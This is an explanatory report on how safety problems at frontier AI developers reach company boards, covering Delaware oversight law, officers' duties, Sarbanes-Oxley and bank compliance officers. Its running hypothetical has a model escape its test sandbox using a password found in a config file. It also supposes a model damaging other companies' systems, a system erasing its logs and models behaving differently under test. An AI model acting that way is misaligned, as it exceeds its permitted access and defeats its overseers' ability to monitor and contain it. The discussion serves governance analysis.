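# Internal reporting and board duties for safety problems in AI companies

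## How does a safety problem reach a company's board?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff test those models, so staff are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous or that a safeguard has failed. The company's board of directors has the power to hold back a product or replace an executive who insists on shipping it. The channels between staff and the board are called internal reporting. The legal question is whether corporate law can oblige particular people inside the company to find such problems and tell the board, and then oblige the board to respond. Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the US state where a large share of American companies incorporate. Its courts have decided most of the cases on how closely directors must monitor what happens inside the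 company.

### Directors, officers and shareholders

Shareholders (Delaware law calls them stockholders) elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that shareholders have no right to direct daily operations. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* gives that authority to the board, which either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Directors act as a group. Normally, a majority of them makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides.

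Officers are the senior executives, such as the chief executive and the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer). *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, lists hiring and firing them among the board's decisions. The Delaware statute lets each company choose its own offices and does not require an officer in charge of safety. Apart from signing certain documents, the only task it assigns to an officer is keeping the minutes of shareholders' and directors' meetings.

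Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters identify a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, each company's directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. *Delaware Clarifies Its Rules Governing Stockholder Derivative Actions* (Keller, 2021) explains that the shareholder must first ask the board to pursue the claim, subject to exceptions.

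Most directors of large American companies work part-time and hold no executive post. *Board 3.0* (2019), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, traces this deliberate arrangement to a 1976 book by the legal scholar Mel Eisenberg, who wanted boards to monitor managers rather than mostly advise them, as earlier boards had. But directors who do not work at a company depend largely on its managers for information about it. *Board 3.0* describes such directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

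*Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) compiles figures on the boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American firms. These boards average just under eleven members and met an average of 7.7 times in 2024, down from 8.1 ten years earlier. Over the same period, regulators and investors kept adding subjects for directors to oversee, from cybersecurity to climate, and directors of large companies now receive hundreds of pages to read before a meeting. "The board meeting time hasn't grown as much," one interviewee said. A privately held AI developer may run its board differently, but its outside directors also have many subjects to oversee in limited time.

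Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that executives at AI companies may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. He treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk while the executives hold the facts. His example is the OpenAI board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett adds that many details of that episode are not public, and it is hard to say what better reporting would have changed.

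### Three steps and an invented case

A board can deal with a safety problem only if three things happen. First, someone has to produce the information by running a test, reading a log or looking into a complaint. Next, someone has to pass it up through managers and officers to the directors, which companies call escalation. Then the board has to act on it, whether by delaying a release, ordering more work or deciding openly that the risk is acceptable. A failure at any step leaves the problem unaddressed, and fixing one step may not help with another.

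In an invented case, a test engineer at a frontier AI developer is checking a model nine days before its planned release. She gives it programming tasks inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the company's other machines. For one run out of fifty, she finds in the log that the model used a password left in a configuration file to connect to a server outside the sandbox, then continued its task from there. Nothing broke, but the release plan assumes that the model stays inside the environment its operators give it, and this run is evidence that it sometimes leaves.

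Suppose everything now goes well. The engineer writes two pages and attaches the log. Her manager sends both, unchanged, to the officer in charge of security, who calls the chief executive and the head of the board's safety committee (a group of directors who oversee safety and security). The directors meet by video the next evening and delay the release by three weeks. Delaware law doesn't slow this down, because directors may meet by telephone or video link, and may act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically.

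Regular board meetings would be much less useful. If a board's 7.7 meetings a year are evenly spaced, they are about 47 days apart, and a nine-day window includes one roughly one time in five. Otherwise, the directors hear about the finding before the release only if someone decides that it can't wait. Directors told Shapira and colleagues that a good deal of board business happens between formal meetings, in calls and over dinner, so a manager who chose to raise the finding early would have opportunities to do so.

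### Where the finding can be lost

If nobody had run the sandbox test, the engineer would have had nothing to report, and even the best escalation procedure would have carried nothing to the board. This can happen without bad faith. Developers may not evaluate a model for certain capabilities, as Schuett points out, and it is not feasible to test for all of them. The result is the same when a test is run but misses a problem. Behaviour in a laboratory may be a poor guide to behaviour in use, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. The company would need a duty to look for problems, because a duty to report known ones does not help in these cases.

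Even if an employee runs the test, her manager may soften the result. Suppose her memo describes a model that left its test environment and reached another server using a password from a file, and the manager's weekly summary reads "sandbox misconfiguration found in testing; fixed". The summary is accurate, since the password should not have been in the file and someone has removed it, but it omits what the model did with the password. People who build a model often also evaluate it during training, and Schuett argues that their incentive to ship quickly may lead them, consciously or not, to play down a worrying result. The pressure is greatest where the company has promised to pause if its safeguards prove inadequate, because an honest finding of inadequacy would trigger an extremely costly pause. Some developers have a separate team or an outside organisation test a model before release,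 which makes the result more trustworthy but does not settle who summarises it for the company's leadership.

A softened summary also changes the directors' legal position. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A board that receives the line about a misconfiguration, and believes it, has probably done nothing wrong. *The Delaware Way* says directors should read management's information critically, but it is hard to question a sentence that gives no hint of what is missing.

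In another version, the memo moves up unchanged until it reaches the company's lawyers. Lawyers ordinarily worry that opponents in a later lawsuit could demand internal documents, and confidential communications made to obtain legal advice are generally protected. So they mark the memo as privileged, cut the distribution list to four people and ask the engineer to stop discussing the matter by email. They can still share the memo with the directors, because their client is the company and the directors govern it. But if none of the four is a director, the memo doesn't reach the board. The engineer, who has stopped writing about the matter as asked, cannot tell whether the board knows.

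Finally, the complete finding may reach the board too late. The security officer includes it after page 200 of the reading for the next regular meeting, which is five weeks away. By then the model has been public for a month. The consequences of the delay depend on how the company released the model. If customers use it through the company's own online service, the company can restrict or withdraw it, although this doesn't undo any harm already done. If the company has published the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back.

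None of these cases requires anyone to lie, so a rule against false statements to the board would miss most of them. Proposals in this area therefore tend to specify who must look for problems, who must tell whom, and how fast.

### Volunteers, appointed reporters and governments

The engineer may see her manager's summary and decide to write to a director herself. That makes her a whistleblower, a worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, either within the company or to an outside body. Staff at AI companies have sometimes done this. Whistleblowers usually act by choice and at their own risk. Schuett says that workers who stay silent usually do so out of loyalty or fear of retaliation. In his similar example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

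A designated reporting officer is a person inside the company whom a law or company rule names to look for problems and report them to a stated recipient. The engineer has to go around her manager to speak up, whereas reporting is the officer's job and she fails at it if she stays silent. The officer also has to search for problems, while a whistleblower can disclose only what she happens to come across. Before each release, the officer would ask for the sandbox logs, and if there were none she would ask why, so she can discover that nobody ran a test. But she may never hear of an odd result that alarmed the people who saw it, so designated officers and whistleblowing work better together. Schuett suggests, for instance, that staff could take concerns to internal audit, a unit that is independent of the managers it checks and reports to the board.

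The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers who run a business full-time must deal with the warning signs they see or report them upward, as part of the oversight duty that directors also owe. *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, highlights the court's remark that such officers may be better placed to notice trouble than "part-time directors who meet a handful of times a year". The ruling covers officers, so it would not ordinarily apply to a test engineer. It also does not make any one officer responsible for actively looking for dangerous behaviour in AI models.

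Internal reporting ends with the board, while reporting to government sends the information to an authority with different powers and interests. A regulator has no revenue at stake in the release, but it may hear only about events that meet a statutory definition, and a single sandbox escape that caused no damage might not. The board can stop the release for any reason it finds good enough. Reporting to government also depends on internal reporting, because a company cannot disclose a problem that the people who sign its disclosures have never heard about.

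### Models that stay inside the company

Now suppose the company intends to use this model only for its own work, writing code and running experiments. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment and define it as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. They work mainly at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. They expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, and say a growing number may never be released. They note that Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024.

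After a model is released, customers, outside researchers, journalists or rivals might find the same problem the engineer found and publish it. These outsiders can't use an internal model. An internal model may also have different safeguards from a commercial version, and more permissions on the company's own systems. In the invented case, the approaching release at least gave someone a reason to ask whether the model was ready, but an internal model may have no launch date, and its use can begin as soon as a few colleagues get access.

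Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies give some internal models little scrutiny, but they say no public evidence settles the matter. They claim more firmly that outsiders cannot confidently work out from public information how a company uses such a model or what risks it poses. The engineer's log may be the only record of the problem. If her manager doesn't pass it on, a customer complaint or outside test is unlikely to bring the problem to the board later.

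## What does corporate law already require of directors and officers?

The directors of the engineer's company already have a legal duty that bears on her log. They must try in good faith to have a system that brings serious problems to the board, and they must respond when a serious warning reaches them. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. The duty isn't in Delaware's corporation statute; judges developed it in lawsuits that shareholders brought after a company had broken the law or hurt people. Those cases are a better guide to boards that did nothing than to boards whose systems existed but worked badly.

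### How judges built the duty

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders sued the directors of an electrical equipment maker for failing to prevent employees from fixing prices with competitors. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors had not known about the scheme and had no reason to suspect it. Without grounds for suspicion, the court held, they had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage to ferret out wrongdoing". This rule gave directors a reason to avoid finding out about wrongdoing. Borden (2013), in *Of Outside Monitors and Inside Monitors*, compares the holding to the old rule that a dog's owner is not liable until the dog has bitten someone.

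Caremark International was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. US law forbids companies from paying for referrals of patients whose treatment the government funds, and prosecutors charged Caremark with doing this through consulting contracts and research grants for doctors. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors to recover the loss, and the two sides settled, subject to a judge's approval. The judge approved the settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), largely because he thought the shareholders' claim was weak. Lawyers had told the directors that the contracts were legal. The company also had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a confidential telephone line for staff to report illegal conduct.

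Allen also argued that *Graham* could not mean that directors may do without a reporting system. A board cannot supervise a company without timely information, and federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 gave companies strong reasons to detect violations and report them to the authorities. He concluded that directors must "attempt in good faith to assure that a corporate information and reporting system" exists, and that the board must consider it adequate. The outcome of the case did not depend on this passage. Allen also acknowledged that it would do little to help plaintiffs, whose claim he called "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

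The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Two men had run a fraud through accounts at AmSouth, a bank whose staff failed to file the reports on suspicious transactions that federal law requires. The bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Its shareholders lost their suit, because AmSouth had an officer, a department and a committee responsible for those reports, and nothing had warned the directors that the arrangement was failing. But the court used the case to state two separate grounds of liability:

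- The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls" (a no-system claim).
- The directors had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", for instance by ignoring a red flag, which is a warning of a serious legal or safety problem (a red-flag claim).

On either ground, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The court classed this kind of failure as disloyalty. A Delaware statute lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Sale (2004), in *Delaware's Good Faith*, criticises the statute for cutting short the development of the law.

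The most useful precedent for an AI developer may be *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it made, closed its plants and ran short of cash. Managers knew that tests had found contamination in earlier years. According to the shareholder, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule that managers must pass on such results, and the minutes gave no sign that directors had heard about them. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to stay informed about it. Managers had safety procedures and dealt with government inspectors, but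 that wasn't enough because neither was a system for informing the board.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers decided when to tell the directors about it. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mostly as a publicity and litigation problem, and did not seriously examine the aircraft's safety until the second. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed both a no-system claim and a red-flag claim to proceed. In the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to reforms. Zurn (2026) recounted in a later Boeing suit, *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, that these included an independent board committee on aerospace safety and at least three directors with relevant expertise.

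Neither *Marchand* nor the 2021 Boeing ruling established that a director was liable. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. A claim that survives this stage still has real settlement value, and some do survive. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* describes a red-flag claim over overdraft practices at Regions, a bank, that survived dismissal. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery also refused to dismiss oversight claims over the drug maker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026).

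### What officers owe

The 2023 McDonald's ruling extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders alleged that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed staff himself. The court refused to dismiss the claim, reasoning that officers owe the company the same basic duties as directors and that a board cannot oversee the company unless officers give it the facts.

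An officer's duty normally covers only the part of the business that she runs. There, she must make a good-faith effort to have information systems, and she must act on red flags or report them. The court added that she might also have to report a sufficiently alarming red flag in somebody else's area. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera notes that lawyers still debate this extension of the duty. He says it requires officers to see that credible warnings are passed up the company "rather than suppressed". Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies the ruling to companies whose AI systems modify their own code or training. A chief technology officer at such a company could be exposed to liability if he received an internal report that the system had begun to erase its logs and did not take it to the board's risk or audit committee.

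In the hypothetical case, this duty would apply to the officer in charge of security and the general counsel. If the security officer read the memo about the sandbox escape and deliberately kept it from the board, she would be the most obvious person in the company to sue. The manager who softened the memo is probably not an officer, so the information can be lost one level below the people who have a duty to report it.

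Officers, like directors, breach the duty of oversight only if they act in bad faith. A security officer who mistakenly thought the finding was minor has not breached the duty. She would have to know that the finding called for action or escalation and choose to do neither. In a later ruling in the McDonald's case, the court dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded once the problem reached them.

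### How bad a board has to be

The second Boeing suit shows how much latitude the law gives directors. After a panel blew out of a 737 in flight in January 2024, shareholders accused the board of ignoring dozens of red flags. By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least twenty-three times in two and a half years. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. The shareholders had filled ninety-five pages with extracts from reports to the board, which she saw mostly as evidence that the reporting system worked. Treating them as proof of guilt, she wrote, "risks recasting the volume and depth of Boeing's reporting" as disloyalty.

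Even gross negligence does not amount to bad faith under this test. A red flag has to make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It also has to resemble what later went wrong. Reports about stray debris in aircraft, for example, did not count as warnings about a panel with missing bolts.

Some Boeing employees were certifying production steps incorrectly. The directors learned from a 2023 report that the problem had remained steady since 2021 and that management's remedies had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still did not regard this as a red flag requiring the board to act, because management was investigating causes, retraining staff and changing its tools. Suppose an AI company's directors read every quarter that models are still leaving their sandboxes and that engineers are working on it. On this reasoning, the directors would probably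 be safe from liability for quite a long time. Commentators differ on whether the ruling changed the law, but either way, a board that receives reports and sees managers responding to them is hard to sue. A commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the ruling as an apparent narrowing of liability, while Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, present it as reaffirming the traditional test.

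### Danger that breaks no law

A different limit may matter more for AI. In 2020, hackers put malicious code into a SolarWinds software update and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including US federal agencies. SolarWinds shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break a law. It reasoned that where no statute or regulation applies, how much effort a company spends on keeping criminals out is a business risk that directors may weigh as they think best. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

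Directors and officers are free to take business risks but not to break the law. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Blue Bell operated under food-safety regulation, so Marchand's lawyers could point to legal obligations that the board had not monitored.

This makes the duty harder to use against a dangerous AI model. If the engineer's model leaves its sandbox and no law forbids or regulates that, a court may treat the release decision as a commercial gamble, even if the possible harm is enormous. The judge in the SolarWinds case wrote that no Delaware court had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but that he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which one might. Harvard University's *Post #6* suggests that some uses of AI could qualify. That is possible, but a plaintiff would be asking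 for a ruling that no Delaware court had made.

An article from Stanford Law School points to SB 53, California's new statute on frontier AI, and advises companies' lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a compliance and safety obligation. Once a statute requires something, directors cannot knowingly let the company ignore it. But the article concedes that a missed filing in California would not prove that a director of a Delaware company acted in bad faith. A plaintiff could use it as one fact among several.

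In *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026), the Court of Chancery explained that a board's oversight duty concerns compliance inside the company and does not extend to detecting misconduct by third parties, according to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026). A board might rely on this limit if a customer used a released model to commit a crime. It would be a weak defence for the sandbox escape, where the company's own system misbehaved on company machines.

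Even where the duty clearly applies, directors choose how to fulfil it. Allen called the level of detail in a reporting system a question of business judgment, and later courts have agreed. A board may use a committee, a quarterly chart or an annual presentation. It does not have to see raw test results or insist on hearing about a dangerous finding before release. But there is a minimum, as shown by *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a case cited by Stanford Law School. An audit committee at the vehicle company Kandi received years of warnings about the company's finances and failed to act on them, and the court would not accept the outward signs of oversight as a defence.

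### Getting a claim into court

A shareholder who wants to bring a derivative suit must usually first ask the board to pursue the claim, which is called making a demand. The shareholder can skip this step only by showing that the directors could not decide impartially, usually because at least half of them face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The court assesses each director separately and expects specific facts, which the shareholder must supply before the court can order the company to hand over internal documents for the lawsuit.

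Most oversight suits end at the motion to dismiss. Borden counted 248 suits that had raised oversight claims under Delaware law by 2013. Fourteen of those claims survived a motion to dismiss, and one led to a finding of liability. The count predates *Marchand*, so it probably understates a plaintiff's chances today. Even so, the second Boeing case failed at this stage. The shareholders had sued ten directors and thirteen officers. Because they couldn't show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue, Zurn dismissed the whole action, including the claims against the officers.

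This means, perversely, that the better an officer is at keeping the board ignorant, the harder it is for a shareholder to sue her on the company's behalf. At the test engineer's company, if the security officer hid the memo, the directors are innocent and can judge impartially whether the company should sue her. A shareholder therefore has to leave the decision to them, and they may well prefer not to publicise what happened.

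#### Company records

Shareholders who suspect a problem can ask to inspect company records before they sue. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025. A shareholder with a proper purpose can now normally obtain only a set list of formal records, such as board and committee minutes, the materials directors received for their decisions, and annual financial statements. Emails and engineers' logs are not on the list. A court may order other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential.

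Formal records are fairly useful for a no-system claim, because two years of minutes that never mention model safety would be good evidence that the board had no way of hearing about it. They are much less useful for a claim against an officer, since the proof that she received a safety memo and did nothing is probably in her email. Their usefulness for a red-flag claim is somewhere in between and depends on how the board responded. The memo should be among the records if the directors received it and decided to release the model anyway, but if they did nothing, the company could argue that the memo had no connection with any decision and so isn't a formal record.

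Records may also help the defence. The second group of Boeing plaintiffs obtained many records, which documented detailed reporting to the board and management's responses, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

#### Private companies

The shareholders of a privately held AI developer are mainly founders, staff and large investors, who may be reluctant to sue a company whose shares they hope to sell at a higher price. The company also publishes less. Borden lists the sources available to plaintiffs before discovery as securities filings, public records and news reports, and a private company usually files no annual report with the securities regulator. Shareholders of a private company can still sue, however. Blue Bell was privately held when one of its shareholders brought the *Marchand* case.

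Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, so Alphabet's shareholders could in principle sue over its problems. But Alphabet's board oversees many other businesses, which makes it harder to call any one of them mission critical. Anthropic may also be going public. In November 2026 CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page carried a *Financial Times* headline reporting that the company had priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. A public listing adds many potential plaintiffs and much more disclosure. But Delaware generally requires plaintiffs to have owned shares at the time of the wrong, so people who buy in an offering cannot sue over earlier failures of oversight.

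#### When a journalist gets there first

Borden proposes lowering these obstacles when journalists report illegal conduct before the board has tried to address it. Courts would then relax the demand requirement and presume that the directors acted in bad faith, and the directors would have to show that their compliance programme worked. He reasons that a company's own monitors have better access than any reporter, so if reporters outperform them, something is probably wrong with the monitoring. His example is the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate for loans between banks. Articles in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2008 prompted a US regulator to start looking into it.

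The idea is appealing where plaintiffs cannot get minutes and emails, because they can still get news reports. It fits AI companies less well. Borden is concerned with illegality, and much of what worries an AI engineer may be legal. A story about an internal model would also nearly always begin with an employee. If an engineer wrote to a journalist and her manager on the same day, the newspaper might well publish first, which would show very little about the company's reporting system. A court would need to ask when the company's staff raised the problem and what happened to their report.

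### What a complaint about the sandbox would have to allege

Suppose the developer released the model, and a month later it left a customer's test environment, used passwords it found there and damaged other companies' systems. The developer paid large settlements, and shareholders could bring a derivative suit to recover those losses for the company. If nothing had followed the escape in the laboratory, they would have had little to recover, however badly the board had behaved.

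A complaint making a no-system claim would have to resemble the one in Marchand. It would allege that the company's main product is a frontier model, that controlling the model is central to the business, and that the board had no safety committee, no regular discussion of test results and no procedure requiring managers to report serious findings to it. It would also cite minutes covering a long enough period to make the gap look deliberate. One annual safety presentation might defeat the claim. If a board committee met every quarter and received the manager's bland summary, the claim would almost certainly fail, even though the summary left out everything the directors needed to know.

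A red-flag claim would require that the directors received the memo or something close to it. The complaint would have to name the directors who received it and the date, show that it described a model using a stolen password to leave its sandbox, and allege that they consciously did nothing. The similarity between the test and the later accident would help the claim. If the accident had instead involved a user getting instructions for a weapon, the sandbox memo would probably be too remote. If the memo was on page 200 of the directors' reading, the parties would argue over whether anyone had noticed it. Delaware courts expect a red flag to be waved in a director's face or at least "visible to the careful observer".

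The plaintiff would also want to show that the company broke the law. If the server that the model reached during testing belonged to another company, the access might have breached computer-crime law, and directors who knew that would find it harder to defend the release as a business decision. According to Stanford Law School, the case is strongest if advisers told the directors that particular design choices would make a system impossible to monitor, and the directors went ahead without adequate reporting. That would be strong evidence, but it requires someone to have clearly warned the board, and the invented company's problem is that nobody did.

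*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported on 14 May that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk. The Boeing ruling in August concerned aircraft manufacturing. A November headline on the CLS Blue Sky Blog mentioned a Delaware fiduciary suit over Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, but the suit appears to concern financing. It therefore remains unclear how a court would apply *Marchand* to an AI developer. Stanford Law School considers it plausible that courts would treat the safety of self-improving AI as mission-critical, but cautions that *Marchand* involved immediate physical danger in a regulated industry.

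### If software filters the complaints

Companies increasingly use AI to sort staff complaints and look for irregularities. In the invented case, the engineer might submit her memo through a reporting tool, and a model might rank it below two hundred others. If the memo never reached the directors as a result, they could not have ignored it, and nobody would have suppressed it.

Matera argues that this does not change the legal standard. A plaintiff still has to prove bad faith, and directors need not understand how the tool works internally. The relevant evidence does change, and the court would look at whether the board knew that the company relied on the tool, whether anyone tested and reviewed it, and whether staff had a way to bypass it. In his view, directors who rely on officers and experts also need to reconsider that reliance from time to time.

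*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also identifies red flags in the monitoring system itself. An unexplained fall in alerts could be as worrying as a surge, and so could a mismatch between the software's reports and the accounts of whistleblowers or regulators. If directors learned that the company's complaint tool had missed several serious reports and left it in place without asking questions, their inaction could support an inference of conscious disregard.

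The account of the standard seems right, but some of its support is weaker than he implies. He describes *Stone* as a case where liability depended on ignoring repeated violations, but the directors in *Stone* won. He also expects AI systems to generate fuller records of how a company handled a warning. They may, but a shareholder in 2026 would still have trouble getting those records before suing, because a tool's logs are not minutes or board materials.

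### Whether the duty moves information upward

Few claims succeed, but Hillary Sale, a law professor, has long defended the duty of good faith for its effect on behaviour inside companies. In 2004 she wrote that it held considerable promise for giving directors and officers incentives to govern properly. She has since described part of this effect as information forcing, meaning that directors who could be liable for having no reporting system will ask for one, and officers who could be liable for hiding a warning will pass it on. On this view, a doctrine can have most of its effect through the advice lawyers give to boards, even if few plaintiffs win.

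Shareholder litigation clearly moved safety information up to the board at Boeing. The company's reforms after the first lawsuit included reports designed to tell the board or its safety committee about significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. Whether this made the aircraft safer is a separate question. The reforms also followed 346 deaths, and Boeing faced pressure from prosecutors and the aviation regulator as well, so it is hard to say how much the threat of a shareholder suit achieves before a disaster.

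Others think the doctrine has grown too large. Yehonatan Shiman's *How Caremark Has Become Oversized* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026) begins with an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers. The claim went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so, and the parties settled on the second day. "Oversized" makes more sense as a complaint about how many corporate disasters now lead to oversight suits, and about the time and money boards spend preparing for them, than as a description of how often courts enter judgments against directors.

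A broad doctrine could even reduce the information that reaches the board. If any report to the board might later be used as evidence in court, a cautious lawyer would advise managers to send fewer reports and to hold back documents like the engineer's memo. Zurn's ruling removes much of the excuse for that advice. A general counsel can now tell directors that they can safely receive detailed warnings as long as they respond in good faith, and that a modest response will usually be enough.

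## Can the law make a company appoint someone who must find and report problems?

The law can require a company to appoint someone to report problems, and in some fields it already does. American banks must appoint a compliance officer, shipping companies must name someone on land whom crews can reach, and a director of a company that supplies parts to nuclear plants can face a personal fine for staying silent about a defect. But several of these people have to report only what they happen to learn. Delaware's oversight duty leaves companies more choice, because directors can design their own reporting system and need not put any particular person in charge of it. A federal requirement would also be harder to avoid than a Delaware one, since a company can reincorporate outside Delaware much more easily than it can leave the United States.

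### Complaints and lawyers at listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 301 requires every member of a listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to be independent. The committee must have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, accounting controls and auditing, and for letting employees raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. An exchange may not list the shares of a company that fails to comply, but the company first gets a chance to fix the problem.

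An employee can use this route to get past her manager only if her concern is about accounting or auditing, and the sandbox memo is about neither. Companies may open the same hotline to other subjects, but section 301 doesn't require them to, and it doesn't require anyone to look for fraud. *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2005) points out that neither the Act nor the rules under it specify what the committee must do with a complaint.

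Section 307 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to write rules that put a duty on individual lawyers. The rules, set out in the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), cover lawyers who represent a company in its dealings with the SEC, including those who advise on documents it will file there. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, who must look into it. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must take the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors, or the full board. She may go straight to the directors if she reasonably believes that reporting to the chief legal officer would be futile.

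A material violation can be a serious breach of fiduciary duty under state law, even if it doesn't involve the accounts. The SEC's definition of such a breach includes abdication of duty, which connects the rule to Delaware's oversight duty. Suppose a securities lawyer at the AI developer learns that the security officer is deliberately hiding the sandbox memo from the directors. Hiding it may well breach the officer's own duty, and the lawyer would then have to report the officer. But if the lawyer sees only the memo, and nobody is hiding it, she has evidence of a dangerous model but no obvious violation of law, so the rule doesn't require her to do anything.

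The lawyer also doesn't have to investigate. Her duty begins when she "becomes aware" of the evidence, and lawyers who draft securities filings probably don't read many engineers' logs. The threshold also makes it easier to stay silent, because the evidence must be so credible that it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to think a violation reasonably likely. The SEC proposed requiring lawyers, in some cases, to withdraw and notify it if their warnings failed, but it left this out of the final rule. She may, but need not, tell the SEC about a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury. If she believes the company fired her for reporting, the rule lets her tell the board but gives her no other help.

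#### The auditor's duty

The same part of federal law places a stricter duty on the outside accounting firm that a company with registered securities must hire to audit its accounts. Under the U.S. Code, the firm's work must include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the financial statements. If the firm finds signs of any illegal act, it must determine whether one likely occurred and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

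The auditor must then report to the full board if a material illegal act remains uncorrected and the failure to correct it is serious enough to change the audit report or justify resigning. The board has one business day to inform the SEC. If the auditor doesn't receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send its own report to the SEC, whether or not it resigns.

Congress has therefore already written a law that requires someone to look for a problem and tell the board, and that gives the board a deadline for telling the SEC. The law is narrow, however. A model leaving its sandbox may not be illegal and is unlikely to affect the financial statements. The law also sets no deadline for fixing the problem.

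### Compliance officers in banks

Banks are well placed to notice when criminals move money, and governments require them to watch for it. Under the U.S. Code (2013), a financial institution's programme against money laundering must include "the designation of a compliance officer", along with internal controls, staff training and an independent audit function. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Anti-money laundering program requirements for banks* makes one or more individuals responsible for coordinating and monitoring day-to-day compliance. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, lists similar rules for casinos, insurers, securities brokers and several other kinds of business.

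The officer's job is to keep the whole system running. The bank itself must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, and federal banking rules require managers to tell the board promptly when it files a report. Regulators see the appointment as only a minimum. AmSouth, the bank in *Stone v. Ritter*, had such an officer and still failed to file the required reports.

The post carries some personal risk. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, for failures in its programme. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. A rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would also require the compliance officer to be located in the United States and accessible to regulators, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*.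 Public comment closed in June, and the accounting firm BDO noted that FinCEN had set no target date for finishing the rule.

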